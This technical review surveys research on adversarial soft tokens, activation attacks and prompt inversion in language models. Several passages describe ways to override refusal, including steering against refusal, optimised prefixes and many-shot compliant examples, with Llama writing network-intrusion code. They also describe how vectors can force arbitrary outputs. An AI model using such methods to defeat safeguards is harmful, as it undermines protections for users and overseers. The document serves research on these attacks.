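These inequalities describe a region of activations, and any point in it gives the right word. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how closely an optimiser can match a single chosen activation.

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude from the demonstration that courts and researchers should be careful about treating a reproduced sentence as proof that a model trained on it, especially when the input is unusual. They also point out that such attacks require knowing the target text in advance, so they cannot reveal information the attacker doesn't already have.

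A target built from a steering vector does not have this limitation. Building one requires examples of the behaviour, but the attacker does not need to know what the model will answer. Jiang and Haghtalab add that worst-case hardness would offer little protection, because an attacker only has to succeed on some harmful targets.

### Twenty soft tokens and an answer in German

Akar placed the soft tokens after the user's prompt. The targets were at the closing tokens of the chat template, so the soft tokens could affect them only through attention.

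To build the targets, Akar ran each prompt without a suffix, added the "answer in German" vector at the template positions in four layers, and recorded the resulting activations. The layers were 10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and 10, 13, 16 and 20 of the 28 in Qwen3-1.7B. Adam then adjusted 20 soft tokens for 150 steps, with a learning rate of 0.05, to reduce the squared distance to all of these activations together. With 30 English prompts, the models answered in German this often:

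| Model | Steering strength 1.0 | Steering strength 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.7% (29 of 30) | 93.3% (28 of 30) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 70.0% (21 of 30) |

An answer counted as a success if a language-detection program labelled it German and it did not consist of repeated phrases. The program sometimes mislabels short German answers that contain English names. Akar did not score whether the answers were correct or useful, so these percentages measure only the language of the output.

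For Gemma at strength 2.0, the steering vector itself worked on 27 of the 30 prompts (90 percent), and the soft suffix worked on 28. A difference of one prompt means little, so the soft suffix evidently worked about as well as the edit it was meant to imitate.

Akar gives no residual distance for the soft suffixes, reporting only that they reached lower losses than any suffix made of real tokens. This shows that the search found inputs with the intended effect, but not whether the activations ended up near the targets or only moved far enough in a helpful direction.

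The distance matters for interpreting Qwen's result at strength 2.0, where the success rate fell because the model often produced empty outputs. Akar attributes this to the vector being too strong and pushing the activations to extreme values that the model could not decode. If so, adding the vector directly should also produce empty outputs, but Akar ran that check only on Gemma. Suffixes of real tokens matched the targets less closely, yet they made Qwen answer in German 96.7 percent of the time at the same strength. This fits Akar's explanation, since the soft tokens may have done worse because they came closer to a bad target.

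### A soft prefix that did not reproduce the steering

Mishra and colleagues describe their trial as preliminary. They put between 1 and 15 soft tokens in front of a prompt, optimised them for that prompt, and kept the number of tokens that gave the best loss. In their published example, they ask Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a program that breaks into a secure network. The model normally refuses, but with steering against refusal it writes a Python script, described in its output as a simulation of an attack.

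The best prefix in this example had four soft tokens. With it, the model produced a fragment of networking code that began in the middle of a line. Mishra and colleagues count this as a failure because the prefix did not reproduce the steered text. But the model did not refuse, and the code was related to the request. A test of whether the model still refuses, comparable to Akar's test of language, might have counted this output as a success.

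They report neither a success rate across prompts nor a distance between activations for this trial. They also say that their theorem about unreachable activations does not extend to soft tokens, so a successful trial would not have contradicted the theorem.

The loss could account for the odd output. Mishra and colleagues do not define it, but prefix-tuning normally uses cross-entropy. For a target text $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and a prompt $s$, this is

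$$-\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_k \mid x,s,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}\big)$$

Each term in the loss is computed with all the earlier tokens correct. In a long program, most tokens are easy to predict from the code before them, so the average loss can be low even if the model gets the first token wrong after the prefix. When the model writes on its own, it has to continue from that mistake. An answer that starts halfway through a line of code looks like this kind of error, but we can't be sure without knowing the loss.

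Both trials also replaced each soft token with the nearest real token in the vocabulary. Akar's suffixes then produced no German answers, and Llama went back to refusing.

### What a prefix can change in attention

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov et al., 2023) shows that, within one attention layer, a prefix cannot change how a token's attention is divided among the other tokens. This limit might seem to explain the failure. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the result in terms of the total attention weight the prefix receives.

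Suppose that a query gives token $j$ the unnormalised weight $e^{s_j}$. Let $Z_C$ be the sum of these weights over the ordinary tokens (the content) and $Z_P$ the sum over the prefix. Without the prefix, token $j$ receives the share $e^{s_j}/Z_C$. With it, the share becomes

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_C+Z_P}=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_C},\qquad \lambda=\frac{Z_P}{Z_C+Z_P}$$

Every share shrinks by the same factor. If three tokens had 60, 30 and 10 percent of the attention and the prefix takes half, they are left with 30, 15 and 5 percent. No prefix can make the second token outrank the first in that layer. The output of the attention head is

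$$o=(1-\lambda)\,o_C+\lambda\,o_P$$

where $o_C$ is the output without the prefix and $o_P$ is a weighted average of the vectors that the prefix contributes. The prefix can pull the output towards $o_P$, but it cannot reorder what the head takes from the content.

This holds for a single layer whose other inputs stay the same. The pull towards $o_P$ changes the residual stream at the positions after the prefix, so the next layer computes different queries, keys and values there. From the second layer onwards, attention to the content can therefore change in ways that the formula rules out for the first layer. A suffix can change less, because it leaves the prompt's own activations unchanged at every layer. It can still change the queries at the template positions, and through them how those positions divide their attention over the prompt. Akar's earliest target is at layer 10, so the one-layer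 limit does not apply to the whole computation leading up to it.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes changed attention patterns substantially, and longer prefixes changed them more, although the tuned models performed badly. The paper presents this as evidence against the popular view that prefix-tuning cannot alter attention. These results don't contradict the formula, since a larger $\lambda$ already changes the overall pattern and later layers can also change the ratios.

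The paper also notes the practical difficulty that a single prefix vector must produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that supplies a useful direction. When the prompt is much longer than the prefix, $\lambda$ tends to be small, which makes the effect small too.

Petrov and colleagues' result alone cannot explain why one trial worked and the other failed, because the same one-layer rule applies to Akar's soft tokens at the template positions.

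### Why the two trials might differ

| | Akar | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Squared distance to activations at four layers | "Best loss", not defined |
| Steering to imitate | At the template positions | At every position, including the reply |
| Placement | After the prompt | Before the prompt |
| Number of soft tokens | 20 | 1 to 15 (4 in the example) |
| Model | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B in the example |
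| Behaviour | Answering in German | Complying with a harmful request |
| Test of success | Language of the answer | Reproducing the steered text |

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in how success is tested. Thousands of different answers would pass a test for German output, but a test for reproducing a given steered generation accepts only that text or something very close to it.

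Mishra and colleagues steer every position. To copy such a run exactly, even at one layer, 15 soft tokens would have to match far more than 15 activations, so in general no solution exists. Akar's method needs a match only at the template positions.

Akar provides some evidence on the extent of the target and the placement of the tokens, though only from the version that searches over real tokens. On Gemma at strength 2.0, moving the optimised tokens from after the prompt to before it reduced the success rate from 86.7 to 60 percent. Extending the target to cover the prompt positions as well reduced it further, to 33.3 percent. Soft tokens might behave the same way, but nobody has repeated the comparison with them.

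The evidence on length is mixed. Li and Liang, who introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), found that performance improved with prefix length up to 200 positions for summarising text but only up to 10 for turning tables into sentences. According to *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021), a prefix can make a full-rank change to an attention head's output only if it has at least as many vectors as the head has dimensions. Heads in models of this size typically have 64 dimensions or more, so 15 or 20 soft tokens are too few for a full-rank change.

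A lack of capacity also doesn't easily explain why the loss was lowest with four tokens. A longer prefix should be able to do nearly everything a shorter one can, for instance if the extra vectors receive very little attention. If 15 tokens did worse than four, the optimiser probably failed to use the longer prefix well.

It is also unclear which vectors Mishra and colleagues optimised. Li and Liang's method learns vectors at every layer, and performance dropped significantly when they tuned only the input embeddings. Mishra and colleagues cite this method and use a standard software library for it, but they also project their soft tokens onto the nearest real tokens, which makes sense only for vectors at the input. If they did train vectors at every layer, their prefix had more freedom than Akar's suffix and still failed. It would also not be an input in the sense used here, because it would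 edit the computation at every layer.

The choice of behaviour may also matter. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) model a prompt as evidence that an ideal predictor uses to update its beliefs about what kind of text it is dealing with. They derive that prompting can adapt the predictor optimally to some tasks, while others require a change to the weights. These models already answer in German when asked, so that behaviour should be among the easier cases. The theory does not establish whether the steered reply to a harmful request is also one of them.

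Akar did not try soft tokens against refusal, and Mishra and colleagues did not try them on language. No one has run both methods on the same model. A useful next experiment would be to apply Akar's loss to Llama-3.2-1B with the refusal vector, placing the soft tokens before the prompt in one run and after it in another, and to report the remaining distance at each layer and the model's behaviour.

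## How much of the output can a few chosen vectors control?

In small language models, a single freely chosen input vector can determine several dozen tokens of the text that follows it. One such vector can make a model with 8 billion parameters write out a passage of more than a thousand tokens. These experiments specify the text but not the activations, so they measure control over what a model writes.

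### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how long a text an attacker can dictate by changing the vectors of a prompt's first few tokens. A later version with the same main results, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), appeared at the ICLR conference. Fort calls these attacks on activations, but the detailed experiments all change the embedding layer's output vectors, before the first transformer layer, so the changed vectors are soft tokens in the terms used here.

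Each run starts with a context of random tokens and a target of $t$ more random tokens, which the model has no way of guessing. The attacker controls the vectors of the first $a$ tokens in the context, and Adam adjusts them for 300 steps to make the target more likely. Fort then counts the share of target tokens that the model ranks first, giving it the correct earlier tokens each time. This way of testing is called teacher forcing. The share falls as the target gets longer, and $t_{\max}$ is the length at which a fitted curve crosses 50 percent. Fort finds that it grows in proportion to the number of controlled vectors:

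$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens per controlled vector. If the attacker can change only a fraction $f$ of the entries in each vector, and the same perturbation has to work in $n$ different contexts, each with its own target, the law becomes $t_{\max}=\kappa fa/n$.

For Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, $t_{\max}$ was 124 tokens with one controlled vector, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight. That is between 114 and 131 tokens per vector. When one vector was used for eight contexts at once, it controlled about 17 tokens in each, or 134 in total. Fitting all the variations together gives $\kappa=128.4$.

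Fort converts this to bits. A vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, which makes 32,768 bits of input. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes $\log_2 50{,}304\approx15.6$ bits, so 128.4 tokens amount to about 2,005 bits of output. The attacker therefore spends about 16.3 input bits for each output bit. Fort calls this ratio the attack resistance:

$$\chi=\frac{dp}{\kappa\log_2|\mathcal V|}$$

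where $p$ is the number of bits per entry. A higher value means that the attacker gets less control for the same number of input bits.

| Model | Entries per vector | Attack multiplier $\kappa$ | Attack resistance $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
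| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

The abstract gives a range of about 16 to 25 for the resistance, which matches the Pythia models, but the range across all eight models is 15 to 49. This is a modest spread, given that their parameter counts differ by a factor of 85. The straight line also fits some models better than others. In Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft, the yield rose from 32 tokens per vector with one vector to 51 with four.

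The 50 percent threshold makes the multiplier look stronger than it is. At $t_{\max}$, half of the target tokens are wrong, so one vector in Pythia-1.4B gets about 64 of 128 tokens right. If the model generated the text from its own previous tokens, it would also diverge from the target at the first mistake. Exact control is possible over shorter texts. In one of Fort's examples, a single vector with 1,024 entries makes a model recite a 40-token passage from a poem. Changing 25 of the entries is enough to make it complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle".

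The controlled vectors can be some distance from the output. In Pythia-70M, putting up to about 100 random tokens between them and the target had no visible effect on the multiplier. Beyond that, the multiplier fell with the logarithm of the distance, to about 8 at 2,000 tokens. For this model at least, the few closing tokens of a chat template would not noticeably reduce the multiplier.

### Replacing tokens instead

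Fort also ran the attack on Pythia-70M with real tokens. The search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position of a 40-token context, keeps the best one, and moves to the next position. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. On average, a replaced token controlled 0.12 output tokens, while a free vector controlled 24.2, about 200 times as many.

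Most of this gap arises because a vector gives the attacker more bits to vary. In Pythia-70M, a vector has 8,192 bits, compared with 15.6 for a token. Per bit, tokens controlled the output more efficiently, needing 8.3 input bits for each output bit, compared with 21.7 for vectors. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained to respond to tokens and never encountered arbitrary vectors in training. Tokens may need even fewer input bits than measured, since a search that never goes back to an earlier position can easily miss better combinations.

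### Does the number of dimensions explain the control?

Fort attributes the success of adversarial attacks to a mismatch in dimension. An image classifier may take 150,528 numbers as input and choose among only 1,000 classes. With so many input dimensions, the region of inputs belonging to one class can border the regions of all the others, so a small step in the right direction reaches any class. In a language model, the experimenter can vary both the input dimension and the number of possible outputs. With $t$ target tokens there are $|\mathcal V|^t$ possible continuations, and for large $t$ their regions can no longer all border one another.

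The proportionality to $a$, $f$ and $1/n$ and the comparison with tokens both agree with this account. If control depended only on the number of input bits, a token should have about 0.0019 times the effect of a vector, and Fort measured about 0.005. But a simpler explanation predicts the same results. If each adjustable number can carry only a limited amount of information, more numbers will determine more tokens, whether or not the regions touch. Fort's algorithm doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the experiments do not test whether a small step is enough.

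The number of dimensions also leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 all have vectors with 2,048 entries and nearly the same vocabulary size, yet their multipliers are 128, 43 and 78. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower multiplier. Fort's formula fits these differences only if each model has its own resistance.

The resistance $\chi$ also depends on how many bits store each vector entry. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for the same vectors would double $\chi$ without making the attack harder. Fort acknowledges that the models probably do not use all 16 bits, so the measure works best for comparing models at the same precision.

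### Cramming a text into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, use much the same method to measure how much text a vector can hold. They train a separate vector for each text, placing it in front of the text and optimising it for up to 5,000 steps, with the model's weights frozen, so that the model predicts each token. They count a length as reached if the model predicts more than 99 percent of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing, over 50 texts of that length.

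They tried this on books from Project Gutenberg, on fan fiction published after October 2024, and on strings of random words. They also measured the information gain, which is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total uncertainty about the text:

$$C_H=H_{\mathrm{LM}}-H_{\mathrm{LM+vector}}$$

The two terms are the cross-entropies of the whole text without and with the vector.

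| Model | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Information gain in bits, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

A vector can make the model reproduce a longer passage from a book than a sequence of random words, because the model can already predict much of the book and the vector only has to supply the rest. The information gain varies much less than the length. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it was 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The fan fiction is newer than the models, so memorised training data can't explain the result. Each model can reproduce texts whose cross-entropy is below a certain number of bits. For texts above that threshold, the vector removes a roughly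 constant number of bits and leaves the rest.

These results agree reasonably well with Fort's. In Fort's experiment, Pythia-1.4B gets half of the 128 tokens right, which is about 1,000 bits. Kuratov and colleagues measure 1,108 bits for random words in the same model. Both also find that Pythia-2.8B holds slightly less than Pythia-1.4B. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B takes up 65,536 bits, about 13 for each bit of information it holds, and as a file it would be larger than the text it encodes.

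The length of text a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced texts of 7,168 tokens, a little less than 16 times the length it reproduced with one. The method also works on Mamba, an architecture without attention.

### When the model writes on its own

A model can reach 99 percent accuracy under teacher forcing and still fail to write the text unaided. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Progressive Cramming* and found that the remaining errors in the Llama models fell almost entirely on the first two tokens. A mistake there spoils everything after it, which may have happened with the soft prefix that Mishra and colleagues optimised. *Progressive Cramming* reports three sets of runs for Llama-3.1-8B in which accuracy under teacher forcing was above 99 percent, but only 0.4, 1.3 and 40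 percent of tokens were right when the model wrote unaided. The standard deviation in the 40 percent set was 49 points, which suggests that the model reproduced some texts in full and others hardly at all.

Progressive cramming avoids the problem by adding one token at a time. The optimiser finds a vector that produces the first token, then starts from that vector to find one that produces the first two. It keeps adding tokens until it can't reach perfect accuracy within a fixed number of steps. If every token is right under teacher forcing, the model also writes the text correctly by itself, because it feeds back the same correct tokens. One vector made Llama-3.1-8B write an average of 1,438 tokens without error in the main experiment and 1,064 in another set of runs. For Pythia-1.4B, the averages were 430 and 544.

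The length of the text depends a good deal on how the vector is optimised. In Pythia-1.4B, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1.0 increased the average length from 188 to 558 tokens. In SmolLM2-1.7B, writing the vector as $e=Wz+b$ and optimising $W$, $z$ and $b$ together raised the average from 335 to 957 tokens, even though the same vectors are available either way, since $b$ can be anything. These lengths are therefore lower bounds on what a vector can do. Fort's multipliers come from only 300 steps, so they are probably lower bounds too, which would make the true resistances lower than the measured ones.

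The depth of the model matters as well. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and crammed texts into the shortened versions:

| Layers kept in Llama-3.1-8B | Average tokens reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 4 | 400 |
| All 32 | 1,438 |

The input vector has 4,096 entries in each case, so its dimension can't explain the difference. A shallow model also predicts ordinary text less well and needs more help from the vector, but this isn't enough to explain the gap. Even at 17 bits per token, the amount needed to specify a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, 97 tokens take about 1,650 bits, while the vector for the full model supplied 4,391. The other model families showed the same trend, except that SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers than with all 24. The number of dimensions limits how much an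 attacker can control, but the control the attacker achieves within that limit depends on the network that processes the vector.

### What a crammed vector does to the model

A vector that makes a model recite a text can make it worse at other tasks. For each question in two multiple-choice tests, Tarasov and colleagues crammed the text into a vector, then put the vector in front of the same text. Llama-3.1-8B still had the full text, but its accuracy fell from 62 to 41 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending of a passage, and from 64 to 43 percent on the science questions of ARC-Easy. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test. On the exam questions of MMLU, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage comes from how the vector was optimised.

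The damage may come from the attention the crammed vector receives, which in some layers is between 20 and 60 percent of the total (the share called $\lambda$ in the previous section). To check, Tarasov and colleagues blocked all attention to the vector in chosen layers and repeated the tests.

Blocking attention to the vector in the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text. Blocking it in the first several layers together restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag. In the late layers, where the vector receives the most attention, blocking any single layer had little effect on either result. Blocking from the last layer downward restored accuracy only when it reached the early layers, after most of the network was already blocked. The vector therefore has its effect in the early layers, and the heavy attention it receives later is mostly a side effect. The same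 pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

This makes crammed vectors a poor way to get new answers out of a model. To produce a new answer, the model must still function while the vector steers it, and a vector optimised only to reproduce a text tends to prevent that. Vectors optimised for a behaviour may do less damage, since Akar's soft tokens at least left the models able to write German.

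### Information, output and internal state

These results are easy to overinterpret because carrying information, forcing an output and setting an internal state are different things. To force any one of $N$ possible texts, a vector must carry at least $\log_2 N$ bits, but it can carry that much information without forcing the output. For example, a vector that lets the model predict 99 percent of a text's tokens correctly under teacher forcing carries nearly all the information in the text, yet the model may still get the first word wrong.

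Forcing a text also requires much less than setting activations. As in the GPT-2 demonstration, the final activation at each step only has to favour the right token, and one vector with 4,096 adjustable entries can achieve this for 1,438 tokens. Setting the activations at 1,438 positions in one layer would require matching about 5.9 million numbers, which 4,096 entries cannot do in general. A long forced text is therefore no evidence that a vector can produce arbitrary activations at even two positions.

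Very different vectors can make the model write the same text. Kuratov and colleagues optimized vectors to reproduce the same 64-token texts from different random starting points, and the vectors for one text were hardly more alike than vectors for different texts. Moving in a straight line between two vectors for the same text introduced errors in the output. Tarasov and colleagues found that even searches from the same starting point, with different learning rates, ended further from each other than from where they began.

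Matching a target at layer $\ell$ in every current position guarantees only the next token, not a long output. The position added for that token attends to earlier positions in the layers below $\ell$, where activations may not match the target's, so the token after it may differ.

In one experiment, Tarasov and colleagues optimized a vector to make Llama-3.1-8B produce a text, with an added loss term that pulls the activations at the text's positions towards the directions they would have without the vector. Applying the term to the first eight layers did not shorten the text (1,633 tokens, compared with about 1,300 without the term). Applying it to all 32 layers cut the length to 193 tokens. Some reduction is unavoidable in that case, because final activations with their ordinary directions would produce the model's ordinary predictions, which the vector has to change. The two goals conflict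 less directly in the early layers, where the vector could satisfy the added term without losing any control over the text.

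## Can a text prompt produce exactly the same activation?

For a typical steering vector, no text prompt produces exactly the steered activation. Mishra and colleagues prove this for idealised models that compute with unlimited precision. But real models round their numbers, and an attacker rarely needs an exact match, so the proof does not rule out text attacks in practice.

### Counting prompts

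Because prompts are countable and the points of activation space are not, a target drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one that text can reach. A real context window also makes the number of prompts finite. Each unreachable point then has some empty space around it, because a finite set cannot come arbitrarily close to a point outside it. (With no limit on length this could fail. Fractions are countable too, yet they come arbitrarily close to every number.)

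But a steered activation is a natural activation (one that the model computes without edits) plus a vector built from other natural activations, so it isn't a random point. For example, subtracting the activation for "Hello" from the activation for "Hallo" gives a steering vector built from two prompts. Adding this vector to the activation for "Hello" gives exactly the activation that the prompt "Hallo" produces.

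Steering at a single layer leaves the layers below it unchanged. If $h_i$ is the natural activation at position $i$ of some text, the steered activation is therefore $h_i+\alpha v$. Another prompt, with activations $h'_k$, reaches it at position $k$ exactly when

$$\alpha v=h'_k-h_i$$

The right-hand side takes only countably many values. If $v$ comes from a continuous distribution, it has zero probability of matching any of them, whatever the model's weights. Likewise, if $v$ is fixed and nonzero, only countably many strengths $\alpha$ could produce a match. Neither result covers steering in practice, where people compute $v$ from the model's own activations and usually set $\alpha$ to a round number such as $-1$. Since nothing about the vector is random, Mishra and colleagues rely on the randomness of the model's initial weights.

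### Why different prompts give different activations

Their method comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different activations at the last position. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights.

For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $c(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their activations in a model with weights $\theta$:

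$$c(\theta)=\|h_s(\theta)-h_{s'}(\theta)\|^2$$

The prompts collide when $c(\theta)=0$. The proof depends on $c$ being real-analytic, which means it equals its Taylor series around every point. If such a function is zero throughout some small region, all its derivatives are zero there, so its Taylor series is zero and the function must be zero everywhere. A real-analytic function is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as scattered points or curves. This can fail for non-analytic functions such as ReLU, which is zero for every negative input but not for positive ones. GeLU, softmax and LayerNorm (with $\varepsilon$ included) are analytic.

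We therefore only need to find one setting of the weights for which the two prompts give different activations. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can give those tokens different embeddings and switch off all the layers, so that the last activation is just the input vector. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one attention head can copy a differing token to the last position. The example shows that $c$ is not zero everywhere, so the weight settings where this pair collides have zero volume. This holds even if real models don't have weights like those in the example. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the collisions for all pairs together also have zero volume.

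The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues show this for gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, where a step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

One exception is that two tokens with identical embeddings are interchangeable in any prompt, although this would not happen by chance. A less artificial exception occurs when a model uses rotary positions without a fixed opening token, and the prompt is one token repeated. Every position starts with the same vector, and the rotations affect only the attention weights. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so every position has the same activation at every layer. Two repetitions and ten repetitions then give identical final activations, whatever the model's weights. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues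 avoids this by using position vectors added to the embeddings, as in GPT-2. A fixed opening token, which many models use, also prevents it.

The experiments support the theorem for ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models or layers they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, well above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting activations. They found no collisions among the roughly 343 billion pairs this produced for Gemma-3-1B.

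### Reading a prompt back from its activations

If every prompt produces different activations, one can in principle recover a prompt from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues propose an algorithm, SipIt, that does this one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$, this takes at most $T|\mathcal V|$ trials.

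SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, SipIt tried only 0.21 percent of the vocabulary on average, or about 270 tokens per position. It also tolerates some noise: if the two closest candidate tokens at a position give activations a distance $\Delta$ apart, an error in the activation smaller than $\Delta/2$ cannot change the result.

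Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on another 100 ten-token prompts and recovered all of them. They compared it with their own method, which optimises a free vector at each position and looks for a matching real token only at the end. Their method recovered 97.5 percent of prompts exactly with up to 2,000 optimisation steps and the 10,000 nearest tokens as candidates, and 35 percent with 600 steps and 100 candidates.

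These targets all came from real text, so a matching token existed at every position, but a continuous search followed by a check of nearby tokens often missed it. The nearest tokens can therefore fail even when suitable ones exist. This weakens the negative results from the soft-token trials described earlier, in which Akar and Mishra and colleagues replaced optimised vectors with their nearest tokens and lost the effect.

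### Three theorems about steering vectors

Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two natural activations in the collision function with a steered one. If the new function is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activation.

Their Theorem 4.2 covers a steering vector drawn at random, independently of the model. In Theorem 4.4, the vector is a difference of means. For fixed contrast prompts, this vector is a sum of activations with fixed coefficients, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. The remaining step is to find weights for which the steered activation differs from the other prompt's. The theorem requires at least two prompts in each contrast set, so it does not cover the "Hello" and "Hallo" example.

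The proof also assumes that the prompts within a contrast set do not all have the same length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Without these assumptions, a larger contrast set could behave like a single pair. For example, if every positive prompt ended in one token and every negative prompt in another, then with all layers switched off the steering vector would be the difference between those two tokens' embeddings, so adding it to one embedding would give the other.

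Mishra and colleagues say that both assumptions hold for all practical contrast sets, but chat templates violate the one about tokens. A template puts the same tokens at the start and end of every prompt, and researchers often collect activations at the end, just before the reply. The theorem as written does not cover steering vectors built from such prompts. It can probably be repaired, because a final token shared by both contrast sets cancels in the subtraction. With the layers switched off, the steering vector is then zero, and two prompts with different last tokens still produce different activations. The proof also chooses position vectors by hand, but the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the experiments have no such vectors because they use rotary positions.

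Theorem 4.5 covers an adversary who picks the steering vector to match a chosen prompt at one position. The same vector also applies at the next position, so a second match requires

$$h'_{k+1}-h_{i+1}=h'_k-h_i$$

which almost surely fails. The result depends on adding the same vector everywhere. Someone who could add a different vector at each position could copy another prompt's activations exactly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes steering methods trained to imitate the activations that a prompt produces. To the extent that they succeed, their targets lie close to activations that text can reach, even if an exact match is still unlikely.

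All three theorems concern text prompts. If we can instead freely choose the input vector at every position, we can reach any of these targets at a single layer, as long as the layers are continuous.

### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered the models against refusal on ten harmful requests and toward an "evil" persona on ten open-ended questions. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in every model, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

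Trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position settles whether any text can produce the activation there, because no earlier tokens affect it. A longer prompt might still produce the same activation at a later position. In a chat system, the test is less informative because the first token is part of the template and never changes, so only one natural activation is possible at that position. Adding any nonzero vector to that activation guarantees a mismatch, even if the vector has no effect on behaviour.

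When they picked the token with the closest activation at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, sometimes with a small change such as a different end-of-turn token. The model then behaved as it does without steering. They found it surprising that this continued even at high steering strengths, but geometry offers an explanation. Let $h$ be the original activation, $h'$ the activation for some other token, and $u$ the direction from $h$ to $h'$, scaled to length one. Comparing the two distances from $h+\alpha v$ shows that the original token remains closer as long as

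$$\alpha\,v^\top u<\tfrac12\|h'-h\|$$

Only the part of the steering vector that points towards the other token matters. In 2,048 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a steering vector of length 10 would move the activation only about 0.2 towards a given alternative. Recovering the original prompt therefore shows that steering does not imitate replacing a single token, but it provides little evidence about prompts that change the context.

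To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues used in-context learning, in which the model sees examples in the prompt and continues the pattern. They put 1 to 64 harmful requests before the test request, each with a compliant answer from the steered model. They then compared two runs over the same test request and steered reply, one with steering but no examples and the other with examples but no steering.

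In Llama, 32 or 64 examples often overcame the refusal, but the distance to the steered activations was smallest with no examples and grew as more were added. In the other two models, and in a version of Llama with 4-bit weights, the increase in distance was "rather flat", and attack success followed different patterns. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce a similar result through different internal processes.

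The distance they measure adds up differences in every direction, including ones that may have nothing to do with refusal. With no examples, both runs contain the same text, so the activations at the steered layer differ only by $\alpha v$. Suppose this vector has length 5. If the examples closed the gap along $v$ from 5 to 1 but also moved the activation by 7 at right angles to $v$, the total distance would rise to

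$$\sqrt{1^2+7^2}\approx7.1$$

The prompt would then have almost reproduced the steering, even though the total distance would suggest it had moved away. A long context probably changes many features unrelated to refusal, so the distance along $v$ would be more informative than the total distance.

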